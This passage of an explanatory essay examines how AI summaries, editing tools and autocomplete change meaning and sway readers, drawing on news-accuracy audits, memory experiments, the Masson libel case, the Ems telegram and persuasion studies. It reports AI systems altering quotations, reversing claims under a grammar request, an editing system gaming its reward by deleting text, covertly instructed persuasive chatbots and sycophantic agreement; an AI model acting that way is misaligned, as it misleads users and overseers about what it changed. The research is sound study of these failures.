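The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%. The 45% has become the number that everyone quotes, but it covers several different failings:

| | Share of answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Any criterion | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy | 20% |
| Context | 14% |

A sourcing issue can mean that the cited page does not support the claim or that the assistant gave no source. The claim may still be true, so the 20% figure for accuracy is closer to what most people would call a wrong answer.

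Gemini also raised the overall figure, which would have been about 34% without it. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. The rate also varied with the type of question. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

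An AI assistant can damage a broadcaster's reputation by misrepresenting its work. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a Radio France comedy segment, reported its jokes as news and altered a quotation from it. It also linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of this.

The raters worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for audiences and want payment for their material, so they had some reason to be strict. There was also no comparison with human work. In a study published in 2005, Scott Maier asked people who had appeared in American local newspaper stories to check them, and they found errors in about 60% of the stories. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 45%, because Maier's sources also counted small slips, but it makes it hard to know how far 45% is above what the same journalists would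 have found in one another's work.

The assistants were already improving. The share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in a smaller BBC test some months earlier to 37% in the BBC's part of the project. The EBU was still quoting the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), although the products tested were by then more than a year old.

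Tests from 2026 suggest that plain factual errors have become less of a problem than poor judgement. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They wrote 30 questions based on false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly rejected the false premise and did better than the search engines. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, which matters because people see those summaries without asking for them.

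Jordaan (2026) reports in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* that three other audits found chatbots that got their facts right but failed on context, which made conspiracy theories seem more respectable than they should. This resembles the kind of misleading headline that Ecker studied, where each statement is true but the emphasis is wrong.

### A missing collision and a changed road sign

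All these readers depended on the summary because they had not seen the events themselves. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) asked whether a summary can also mislead people about something they have seen.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes how researchers first had AI models summarise two 25-second animated clips in which a red car drives up to a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian. The clips differ only in the road sign, a stop sign in one and a yield sign in the other. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised each clip five times, with instructions to be factual and neutral, write at least 300 words and invent nothing. Of the 20 summaries, 19 failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out about half of the central details, and 60% of them added things that were not in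 the clip.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a cheap model, but a weak model alone cannot explain the result, since at least nine of ChatGPT's ten summaries also missed the collision. The result still covers only one event and one prompt. In *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025), reviewers judged summaries of 120 varied clips and found 64% complete and 55% free of factual errors. Those rates are poor for legal work, but far better than one in 20.

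The wording of a request can also change error rates, sometimes for the worse. PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* describes a test in which models summarising scientific research were nearly twice as likely to overgeneralise the findings when told to avoid inaccuracies.

For the memory experiment, Sim and colleagues showed people one of the two clips. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary and took a test of 12 two-choice questions. The key question was which sign the car had approached. Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues had used the same switch of signs in 1978, in one of the founding studies of how later information distorts memory.

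Among the 328 participants who passed the attention checks, 83.6% of those who had read an accurate summary chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong one. The odds of a right answer were about six times higher after an accurate summary. Participants correctly remembered whether the clip showed day or night 96.6% of the time, so they had not simply forgotten it. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that telling people the summary was written by an AI rather than a human made no difference to how many accepted the error. Their trust in AI and familiarity with it made no difference either.

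The two halves of the study are less closely connected than the headlines about it implied. The researchers themselves put the error about the sign into the misleading summaries, by splicing together AI-generated sentences. Nobody tested whether leaving a collision out of a summary makes people forget it, which seems much less likely than a summary confusing them about a sign.

The 39-point gap also combines memory loss with answers that participants took from the summary. Some participants probably never noticed the sign, so they had no memory of it to lose. They could still pick the right answer after reading an accurate summary, or the wrong one after reading a misleading summary. This distinction is important to a psychologist, but it matters less to a police force whose officers check an AI summary before they write a statement, because the wrong sign ends up in the statement either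 way.

Errors of this kind may last at least a few days. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) reports an experiment in which 200 people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions, some of them misleading. Those interviewed by an AI chatbot formed more false memories than those who filled in a survey, and still had as many a week later. There is little evidence about longer periods.

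An accurate summary can teach readers facts effectively even when it is slanted. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested how well people remembered historical facts after reading an AI-generated summary, an expert's blog post or a Wikipedia article. Readers of the AI summaries scored higher than the others in both experiments, whether or not they knew that an AI had written the text. They also scored higher than the others when the summary was politically biased. A reader who has learned a lot from a slanted summary has little reason to suspect it.

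### Influence that readers do not notice

Summaries can also influence whether people want to buy a product. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes an experiment in which some participants read positive product reviews and others read AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The researchers attributed the difference to changes in framing. Favourable reviews often include complaints, which a summary can leave out.

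AI summaries can sway even readers who are sceptical of them. *First Impressions* (2026) examined how people used AI summaries that appeared alongside user reviews. Participants said that they trusted the reviews more and that they sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. But the AI summary was the stronger influence about twice as often as participants ranked it as the stronger one, and it swayed some people who had marked it as unhelpful. These participants already believed that AI makes mistakes, so a warning to that effect would have given them no new information.

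## When an edit changes the meaning

An edit makes a material change in meaning when it changes a text's claims enough to matter to a reader. The edit that turned "Police questioned Lee" into "Police suspect Lee" did this, because neighbours treat a suspect differently from a witness. Most edits, such as correcting a misspelling of "questioned", leave readers with the same understanding of the text.

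### Five kinds of edit

Suppose a tenant drafts a complaint to a landlord: "I dont think the roof repair was done properly, so I'd like someone to look at it again." An editor could make any of the following changes.

| Kind of edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Correction | I don't think the roof repair was done properly, so I'd like someone to look at it again. |
| Rewording | I doubt that the roof repair was done properly, so I'd like someone to inspect it again. |
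| Shortening | I'd like someone to look at the roof repair again. |
| Change of tone | Sorry to bother you, but I don't think the roof repair was done properly. Could someone possibly look at it again? |
| Change of claim | The roof repair was not done properly, so someone needs to redo it. |

Only the last version makes a new claim. It turns the tenant's doubt into a fact and the request for an inspection into a demand for new work. But the other edits can also affect what the landlord understands. The shortened version leaves out the complaint, so the landlord could mistake it for a request for a routine check, and the apologetic one makes the problem sound less urgent.

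Even a correction can change a claim. "The tenants who complained got refunds" means some tenants complained. With a comma after "tenants" and another after "complained", it means all the tenants complained. The number of words an editor changes is therefore a poor measure of how much the meaning changes.

Copy editors reduce the risk by changing as little as they can. Abdulhai and colleagues, citing *The Copyeditor's Handbook* by Amy Einsohn and Marilyn Schwartz, describe the professional norm as small, targeted edits that preserve the author's voice. A copy editor who can't tell what a sentence means will normally ask the author instead of guessing. The difference between light and heavy editing also matters in law, because the EU's AI Act exempts "standard editing" from its requirement to mark AI output.

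### Altered quotations in *Masson*

The best-known legal test for a change of meaning comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). The journalist Janet Malcolm had written a long article about Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst who had lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives. She quoted him at length, he came across as vain and reckless, and he sued for libel. Malcolm had more than 40 hours of interviews on tape, but six of the passages she printed in quotation marks did not match anything on the tapes. She said some of their conversations had not been recorded, which Masson disputed.

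As a public figure, Masson had to prove that Malcolm had knowingly or recklessly published a defamatory falsehood. He argued that any deliberate change to a quotation, beyond fixing grammar or syntax, should count as a knowing falsehood. The Court rejected this because reporters often reconstruct speech from notes, and even with a recording they have to add punctuation and tidy rambling sentences. The justices saw no way for a jury to separate "cleaning up" from other changes except by asking what the words would mean to a reasonable reader. They held that a deliberate alteration amounts to knowing falsity only if it "results in a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement".

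The Court then compared the six passages with the tapes. Masson had said he "just liked" the name Moussaieff, which he had taken as his middle name, but Malcolm quoted him as saying "it sounded better". The Court found no material difference. On the tape, Masson said that two senior colleagues thought him too junior for important analysts to be seen with. The article quoted him as saying that he was like an "intellectual gigolo" to them. The Court held that a jury could find this change material, and it reached the same conclusion about the other four passages.

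One of those four resulted mainly from a cut. Masson had described how Kurt Eissler, the head of the archives, urged him to keep quiet about his dismissal. Eissler told him that silence was honourable and would save face, and that the archives might take him back in a few years. Masson commented that Eissler "had the wrong man". Malcolm left out the saving of face and the possible return. Although nearly all the remaining words were Masson's, in print he seemed to be calling himself the wrong man to do the honourable thing.

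Justice Byron White, joined by Antonin Scalia, thought the majority too lenient. He reasoned that an author who uses quotation marks claims the person spoke those words, so an author who knows otherwise is publishing a known falsehood, whether or not the meaning changes. Under the majority's rule, he complained, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much". White's rule would be easier to apply, since it requires only comparing the words. But under it, "it sounded better" and "intellectual gigolo" would be equally false, and the difference between them would matter only in deciding whether the quotation harmed the speaker's reputation.

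Masson eventually lost. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the jury in a second trial found some of the statements false and one defamatory, but did not find that Malcolm had been reckless. An edit can therefore change the meaning without making the writer liable.

The majority's comparison suits AI editing well because it works the same way whether a person or a program made the change. The Court also distinguished quotation from interpretation. In an earlier case, *Time* magazine had summarised a government report on police brutality without mentioning that the events it described were allegations. The Court had ruled for the magazine, partly because the report itself was unclear about whether the allegations were true. In *Masson* it refused to give quotations the same latitude, because readers take quotation marks to mean that the words are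 the speaker's own. An email that an assistant has rewritten carries no quotation marks, but the recipient still reads it as the sender's own words, which is a reason to hold rewriting to the stricter standard.

The "reasonable reader" is harder to carry over to private messages. A magazine's readers don't know the person quoted, but the recipient of a message may know the sender well. If an AI system changes a father's usual "love, Dad" to "kind regards", a stranger would see no change in meaning, but his daughter might wonder what she has done wrong.

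### The Ems telegram

A change in meaning is hardest to judge when an editor has mostly cut words. The most famous example is Otto von Bismarck's edit of the Ems telegram in July 1870. Prince Leopold, a relative of King Wilhelm I of Prussia, had given up his candidacy for the Spanish throne that month after France objected. The French ambassador, Count Benedetti, then approached the king at the German spa town of Bad Ems and asked him to promise never to support such a candidacy again. Wilhelm refused. An official, Heinrich Abeken, telegraphed an account to Bismarck, the chancellor, who had the king's permission to release the news. Bismarck wanted war with France, and he edited the telegram before giving it to the press.

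*Original and Edited Versions of the Ems Dispatch (July 13, 1870)* prints both texts in English. In Abeken's original, the king explains that nobody can make a promise binding for all time. After receiving a letter confirming that the prince has withdrawn, the king decides not to see Benedetti again. He sends an adjutant to tell Benedetti that the confirmation has come and that the king has "nothing further to say". A reader would gather that the matter was more or less settled.

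Bismarck's version leaves out the king's explanation and the letter. Benedetti makes his demand, the king refuses to receive him again, and the adjutant tells him only that the king has nothing further to say, which now sounds like a snub even though the closing words are the same.

In his memoirs, excerpted in German History in Documents and Images, Bismarck insisted that he had shortened the text "by striking out words, but without adding or altering". He thought the effect came from the form, because Abeken's version read like part of an ongoing negotiation, while his own sounded final. The German texts in *Die ursprüngliche und bearbeitete Fassung der Emser Depesche (13. Juli 1870)* show that he did slightly more than cut. He added an opening clause saying that Spain had officially told France of the withdrawal, which made the new French demand look gratuitous. He also changed Abeken's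 statement that the king had "decided" (*beschlossen*) not to receive the ambassador to say that the king had "refused" (*abgelehnt*) to receive him.

Bismarck still invented nothing. He also removed the king's complaint that Benedetti had been pushy, which might have offended the French too. *Ems Dispatch, Bismarck's Edited Version* describes how the German public saw an insulting ultimatum to their king, while the French saw a rude rejection of their ambassador. The French news agency Havas made things worse by keeping the word "adjutant", which in French means a non-commissioned officer, so the king seemed to have sent a sergeant. France declared war six days after the telegram, but its government had its own reasons to fight, so the telegram was at most a trigger.

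Bismarck's edit was material by the standard in *Masson* because it affected readers differently than the full report would have. Yet a fact-checker going through the press version line by line would have found almost nothing to correct. Checks on AI summaries often work the same way, testing whether the source supports each statement. They also need to test whether anything left out would change how a reader understands the rest.

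### A hundred essays about money

Abdulhai and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure how AI writing tools change what people say. In their first experiment, 100 native English speakers in the United States each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 a chatbot, GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked.

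The researchers counted 28 of the 55 people as light users and the other 27 as heavy users. The light users said the chatbot had written less than 40% of their essay, and their chat logs confirmed this. Some of them asked the chatbot for arguments or feedback, and others did not use it to write anything.

Neutral essays, which took neither side, were 68.9% more common among the heavy users than among the people who wrote without AI. This increase is relative, so if 30 in every 100 essays written without AI were neutral, about 51 in every 100 from heavy users would be. The heavy users' essays also had half as many pronouns, because they argued less from personal experience. Heavy users found their essays less creative and less like their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them. The light users resembled the people who wrote without AI, both in what they wrote and in how they rated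 it.

The weak point is that people were randomly assigned a chatbot but chose how heavily to use it. Those without a firm opinion about money may have been more likely to let the chatbot write, and they might have written a neutral essay anyway. Comparing everyone who had a chatbot with everyone who did not would avoid this problem, but the effect would probably be smaller. If the light users were neutral as often as the people without AI, the increase across all 55 would be about 34%.

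The questionnaire before the task asked about writing habits and attitudes to AI, but not about money and happiness, so nobody knows what the heavy users believed beforehand. The researchers' conclusion that the essays failed to convey these users' actual opinions therefore goes further than the data. One heavy user's chat log shows how hard it is to tell whether an essay reflects its writer's opinion. The user asked for ideas, and the chatbot's list included the point that money matters less once people have met their basic needs. The user then requested an introduction arguing that people need some money but that money alone can't make them happy. The user chose this balanced position, but perhaps only because the chatbot had just suggested it.

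Another AI model, GPT-4o, classified each essay by the side it took. Many of the essays are hard to classify. One participant who wrote without AI argued that money brings happiness when it pays for food, safety and medical care, which could reasonably count as either "for" or "neutral". If GPT-4o tends to classify a chatbot's smooth, qualified prose as neutral, some of the increase reflects a change in style rather than opinion.

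### Eighty-six essays about self-driving cars

The second experiment tested editing itself, using essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student revised their draft after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the original drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the expert's comments, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

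They used five instructions: a general revision, a "minimal" edit, a grammar edit, a completion that treated the draft as an opening paragraph, and an expansion with more detail.

The researchers used embeddings to measure how far each revision moved from its draft. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which gives its position in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The model is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, so the farther a revision is from its draft, the more the edit probably changed the meaning. The direction of the move can also be compared across essays.

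The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. The models moved them further, mostly in the same direction, to a part of the map where no student's essay had been. The models also replaced much more of the vocabulary, cut pronouns by 40% to 60% in general revisions, and used more emotional words, both positive and negative.

A student listed four objections to self-driving cars and conceded that "both sides make valid points" before concluding in favour of the cars. In one general revision, GPT-5 mini kept the conclusion but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology was imperfect, so the student no longer sounded like someone who had weighed both sides.

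Claude Haiku's grammar edit made changes that no rule of grammar required. It reversed a student's premise about the drawbacks of self-driving cars. It also added the condition "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages", which turned a doubt about the cars into a promise that they would be worth having, and a claim that the tension caused by their introduction would last until production costs fell.

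That example shows what can happen but not how often. The researchers report that the edits tended to make essays more favourable to self-driving cars, but they base this on reading examples, not on counting changed conclusions. The embeddings cannot be used to get that count, because distance on the map does not measure how much the claims changed. An embedding model may place "The brakes failed" and "The brakes did not fail" close together because they share a subject and most of their words. A formal rewrite that keeps every claim can land much further from the original.

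The instructions matter as well, and a narrower one helped a good deal. The "minimal" prompt told the models to "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which a copy editor would not call a minimal edit. Without expert comments, this prompt moved the essays much further than the grammar prompt did, about five times as far with GPT-5 mini and about nine times as far with Gemini.

When those two models were given the expert's comments, their grammar edits moved the text roughly three times as far, as measured with a second embedding model. The comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so they conflicted with the request to fix the grammar, and some of the changes may have been ones the expert wanted. This doesn't excuse reversing a premise, but it makes the grammar results look worse than they would for someone who just clicks "proofread".

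The researchers also examined peer reviews from a machine learning conference, where a detection program had classified about a fifth of the reviews as AI-generated. Those reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for reviews by people, though the study's abstract describes this 0.3-point gap as a full point. The AI-generated reviews also placed less emphasis on clarity and more on whether other researchers could reproduce the work. This is evidence about AI writing in general more than about editing, since AI had written these reviews outright.

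### Whether newer models edit more faithfully

Later research suggests that even large models differ greatly in how much they change unnecessarily. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) gave models broken computer programs for which the smallest possible repair was known. GPT-5.5, at a high reasoning setting, fixed 82% of them at the first attempt, but its unnecessary changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7. Opus combined a high success rate with small edits, so a model can repair programs well without rewriting heavily. Essays are harder to test because they have no single smallest repair.

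Errors also accumulate when a model edits the same text repeatedly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. The best of them, including GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, had corrupted an average of 25% of the content after 20 interactions. The errors were rare but severe. Newer models may do better, but a mistake can still pass from one draft to the next, as it did along the old chain of wire editors.

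Developers can train models to preserve more of a text's meaning when they edit. *RLDE* (2026) describes an editing system that loses points in training when its edits discard meaning. The system scored 0.93 on a measure of preserved meaning with this penalty and 0.62 without it. Without the penalty, it learned to delete text, and its edited versions were 55% as long as the originals. A system that developers reward only for readable prose can improve its score by removing whatever is hard to read. The measure of preserved meaning is automatic, so a high score does not guarantee that every claim survived.

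A second AI model could also check the edit. Kaliutau (2026) tested this on scientific prose in *Same Change, Different Meaning*. He altered how certain, frequent or precise a statement was, for example by changing "may" to "will", and asked four models whether the meaning had stayed the same. The models saw the same altered sentence either on its own or inside a passage that had been rewritten more broadly. They wrongly approved the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often in the broader rewrite. Giving them a short checklist of the text's commitments cut wrong approvals by 24 to 76 points. Only three of the comparisons met all of Kaliutau's preset criteria for data coverage and controls, but the effects all ran in the same direction.

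People may well have the same difficulty, though Kaliutau tested only models. A user who asks for a correction and gets a complete rewrite has to find one changed claim among dozens of harmless changes. An assistant that makes fewer changes and marks each one gives the user a much better chance of noticing that "questioned" has become "suspect".

### Suggestions that arrive before the draft

Comparing two versions of a text requires an earlier version, but autocomplete can influence a text while the person is still writing it, before any other version exists. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) studied this in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Everyone wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and then an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.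 Some of them received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

The AI's suggestions made Indian and American writing more alike. The average similarity between essays from the two countries, measured with embeddings, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 means identical. A simple program that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without AI and 83.5% with it. For the emails, which contained few obvious clues such as the names of dishes, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, not much better than guessing. The Indian writers moved towards the Americans' usual style more than the reverse.

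Correcting the Indian writers' English does not explain this. The suggestions reduced grammatical errors by similar amounts in both groups, and the reduction among the Indian writers was not statistically significant.

The essays show what was lost. One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family. Another, who used AI, wrote about liking the festival "because of the lights and sweets" and called it a time of happiness and warmth, although that essay also mentioned the traditional lamps. A participant who wrote without AI described making biryani in the Malabar style and eating it with lemon pickle and date chutney. Another, who used AI, praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices". A fact-checker would find nothing false in any of these statements.

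The study was small, and its statistics make the similarity result look more certain than it is. Agarwal and colleagues compared every Indian essay with every American essay on the same topic, which produced 6,960 pairs from only 118 people, and they treated those pairs as independent in their test. GPT-4o is also an old model now. But the drop in the program's accuracy on the emails is large, and it fits what the model tended to suggest.

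For food, the AI's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and for festivals it was always Christmas. Most Indian participants wrote about something else. None of the 24 who wrote without AI chose sushi as their favourite food, while three of the 36 who had suggestions did. With numbers this small, this difference could be chance, and there is no earlier draft to show what those three would have written without the suggestions.

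## How being edited changes the writer

Editors can also influence text they never change, because a writer who expects a change may make it in advance. Breed (1955), a sociologist who had worked on newspapers, described in *Social Control in the Newsroom* how American reporters came to do this. He interviewed about 120 newspapermen, mostly in the north-eastern United States, at papers that sold between 10,000 and 100,000 copies a day.

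### A policy that nobody stated

Breed thought every newspaper had a policy, by which he meant a fairly consistent leaning on subjects such as politics, business and labour. It showed in the news columns and headlines as well as the editorials. Staff slanted the news by leaving things out or putting an unwelcome story on an inside page, but hardly ever by lying. The publisher set the policy but could not openly order anyone to follow it, because journalistic ethics forbade slanting. Many reporters also disagreed with it. Of 72 staff whose views Breed recorded, 42 were more liberal than their paper and only three were more conservative. Reporters usually followed the policy anyway.

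Nobody explained a newspaper's policy to newcomers, who told Breed they had picked it up "by osmosis". A new reporter read the paper and modelled his stories on it. If a story broke the policy, an editor changed it and usually blamed a lack of time or space. He learned little from a single cut, but "if things are blue-pencilled consistently", one reporter said, "you learn he has a prejudice in that regard". Some cuts came with a mild rebuke, such as "Joe, don't do that when you're writing about the mayor".

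After a few of these incidents, reporters began to predict the changes and write to avoid them. "I learn to try and guess what the boss will want," one said. He had been following a union's strike preparations until his boss said something about it. He "took the hint", and the paper ran less about the strike. Once reporters write this way, the editor has little left to cut. A researcher who compared drafts with printed stories might find the least editing at the papers where editors had the most influence.

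Breed gave six reasons why reporters conformed to their paper's policy. The publisher could punish them, although this mattered less than it might seem, since one editor had fired only two people in 12 years. Reporters respected their senior colleagues and felt grateful to the editors who had trained them. They wanted promotion, and an easy way to get noticed was to write front-page stories, which had to fit the policy. Their union didn't get involved in policy. They enjoyed the work and the company, and chasing news every day left them little energy for arguments about fairness. Breed considered respect for senior colleagues the most important reason, because it varied most between papers. Where it was missing, reporters were apathetic about the policy and sometimes hostile to it.

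Reporters could also get around the policy. It was often vague, and a reporter who had gathered the facts knew more than his editor and could choose whom to quote. He could pass a story to a friend at another paper, then tell his own editor that it was now too big to ignore. He had more freedom on his regular beat and with stories he had thought of himself. Star writers had more freedom than beginners. One reporter just north of the Mason-Dixon line worked overtime on carefully documented stories about race relations. His boss disagreed with the idea but defended his right to publish them.

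Breed relied on what people told him, and his sample was not random. His evidence is good on how reporters learned to follow their paper's policy in their writing, but weaker on whether they came to believe in it. Among staff under 35, 34 of 46 were more liberal than their paper, compared with only eight of the 26 older ones. Breed suggested that the older men had "mellowed", but the dissenters may have left for other jobs, or the older generation may always have been more conservative.

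### Autocomplete with an opinion

Experiments with AI writing assistants have measured both what people write and what they say they believe afterwards. In the first of these, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word. For half of these people, a hidden instruction told the model to explain why social media was good for society, and for the other half, why it was bad.

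Independent judges then rated the posts sentence by sentence. Favourable suggestions raised the share of sentences praising social media from 28% to 45%, and hostile ones raised the share criticising it from 36% to 53%. The researchers describe each group of writers as about twice as likely to agree with the model. This refers to the odds; the shares rose by about 61% and 47%.

In a survey after the task, 45% of people who received favourable suggestions said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone and 26% of those who received hostile suggestions. The suggestions affected people's opinions less than half as much as they affected their writing.

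Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help from the model, so they had not simply accepted whatever it suggested in order to finish early. Those who spent four to six minutes on the post still leaned towards the model's side, though only about half as much as those who finished in under 160 seconds.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) took this further with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people, with the plan of analysis published in advance. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Some wrote alone, and some received pro-testing suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5. Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without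 assistance.

People who had the biased autocomplete ended up almost half a point closer to the position it was biased toward than those who wrote alone, on a five-point scale from "no" to "yes". Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions.

The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the autocomplete. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the autocomplete influences people partly by getting them to put biased views into their own writing. Psychologists have several explanations for why this might change someone's mind. People may adjust an opinion to fit what they have just written, or infer their opinion from it. Writing about one side may also make its arguments easier to recall when people answer the survey.

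However, the comparison with the list does not settle whether writing caused the shift. People can skim a list, whereas autocomplete offers an argument just when the writer is looking for one. Writing also does not easily explain the shift among people who accepted no suggestions, unless they put the suggestions into their own words. Reading an argument at the right moment may by itself account for much of the shift.

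### Warnings that did not help

In the second experiment, the researchers measured people's opinions weeks before they wrote, to see how far each person's views moved. The 1,097 participants each wrote about one of four topics, either alone or with suggestions from GPT-4. According to Cornell University's press release, *AI assistants can sway writers’ attitudes, even when they’re watching for bias* (2026), the suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and conservative on fracking and voting rights for people convicted of felonies. Participants who received suggestions again moved towards the AI's side, while those who wrote alone did not.

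The researchers told some participants before the task that the assistant was biased, and told others afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift. With about 1,100 people split among several groups, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it would probably have detected a large one.

The team had expected the warning to help because most people in the first experiment had not noticed the bias. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those with AI support called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". But people's failure to notice the bias may explain less of its influence than it seems to, because a person can know that a suggestion is one-sided and still find its argument convincing, and the warning didn't supply the arguments for the other side. Breed's reporters knew their papers' policies well and wrote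 to fit them anyway. Mor Naaman, the study's senior author, told Science News that he now writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI for help, which, unlike a warning, gives him something to compare the AI's version with.

### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

These experiments assigned everyone a topic and made sure they saw the biased text. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups for another eight weeks.

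For one group, the chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could spend only a sentence or two on this, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

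Velez and colleagues estimated how covert argument and open conversation affected a hypothetical vote to pay every adult citizen $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the vote by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a fuller measure based on three questions, the covert effect was just large enough to distinguish from zero.

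On the five-point scale, the open conversation moved opinions about as much as the biased autocomplete had. The questions differed, so the similarity may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that the gap is not mainly due to the difference between chatbots and writing assistants.

| | Biased autocomplete | Covert chatbot | Open persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the subject | Researchers | Participants | Researchers |
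| Exposure to the argument | Suggestions throughout an essay | A sentence or two, in about 3% of conversations | One whole conversation |
| When the survey came | Straight afterwards | After eight weeks | Straight afterwards |
| Shift on a five-point scale | Almost 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.49 |

The most obvious explanation is that the covert chatbot rarely had the chance to argue. After five weeks, it had mentioned basic income to only a third of its users. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story and suggestions for conversation topics to everyone's home page, but 40% still never saw basic income mentioned. Adjusting for the people the chatbot didn't reach roughly doubles the estimated effect, to 0.09 points, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

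The rest of the gap probably reflects how brief the argument was and how long ago people had read it. When the covert chatbot did bring up basic income, the sentences that named it came to about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The covert effect was about three times as large among people who had discussed a relevant subject within a day of the survey. They had chosen when to have those conversations, so they may have differed from the others in other ways, but the pattern fits an effect that fades within days. Repetition did not seem to make up for this, since the third of users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings got more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third but were no more persuaded.

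Velez's chatbots always argued against the user's own view, whereas the autocomplete leaned the same way for everyone and so agreed with some people from the start. Nobody in the eight-week study had to write in favour of the chatbot's position, so the study cannot show what biased autocomplete would do over two months of ordinary email.

Few emails concern basic income or the death penalty, which would probably limit the effect of a hidden political bias in email as well. A bias in tone would be much less limited, because an assistant that softens every criticism can alter any message that contains one.

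The covert chatbot's users were slightly more likely than others to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it. Each difference was a little over a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, so most people may have noticed nothing.

### How long the shifts last

The autocomplete experiments measured opinions only shortly after the writing. Velez and colleagues planned another survey four weeks after the first but dropped it because the covert effect was so small, so it is also unclear how much of the 21-point shift lasted.

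The best clue to how long such effects last comes from a pilot they ran on the same chatbot. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly instructed either to stress the benefits for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about half as much as the later open conversation on basic income. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero, after about nine. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports another set of experiments, in which conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days. All these people were chatting with an AI, though, and opinions that people have put into their own words might last longer.

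### Whether ordinary assistants lean enough

Jakesch and colleagues found that GPT-3 tended to switch from its assigned opinion to the writer's once the writer had argued strongly for the other side, so they had to keep inserting the hidden instruction into the text. Newer models may also tend to agree with the writer. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 11 leading models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did. An assistant like this would mostly reinforce what a writer already thinks, and its own leanings would matter more to writers who are undecided.

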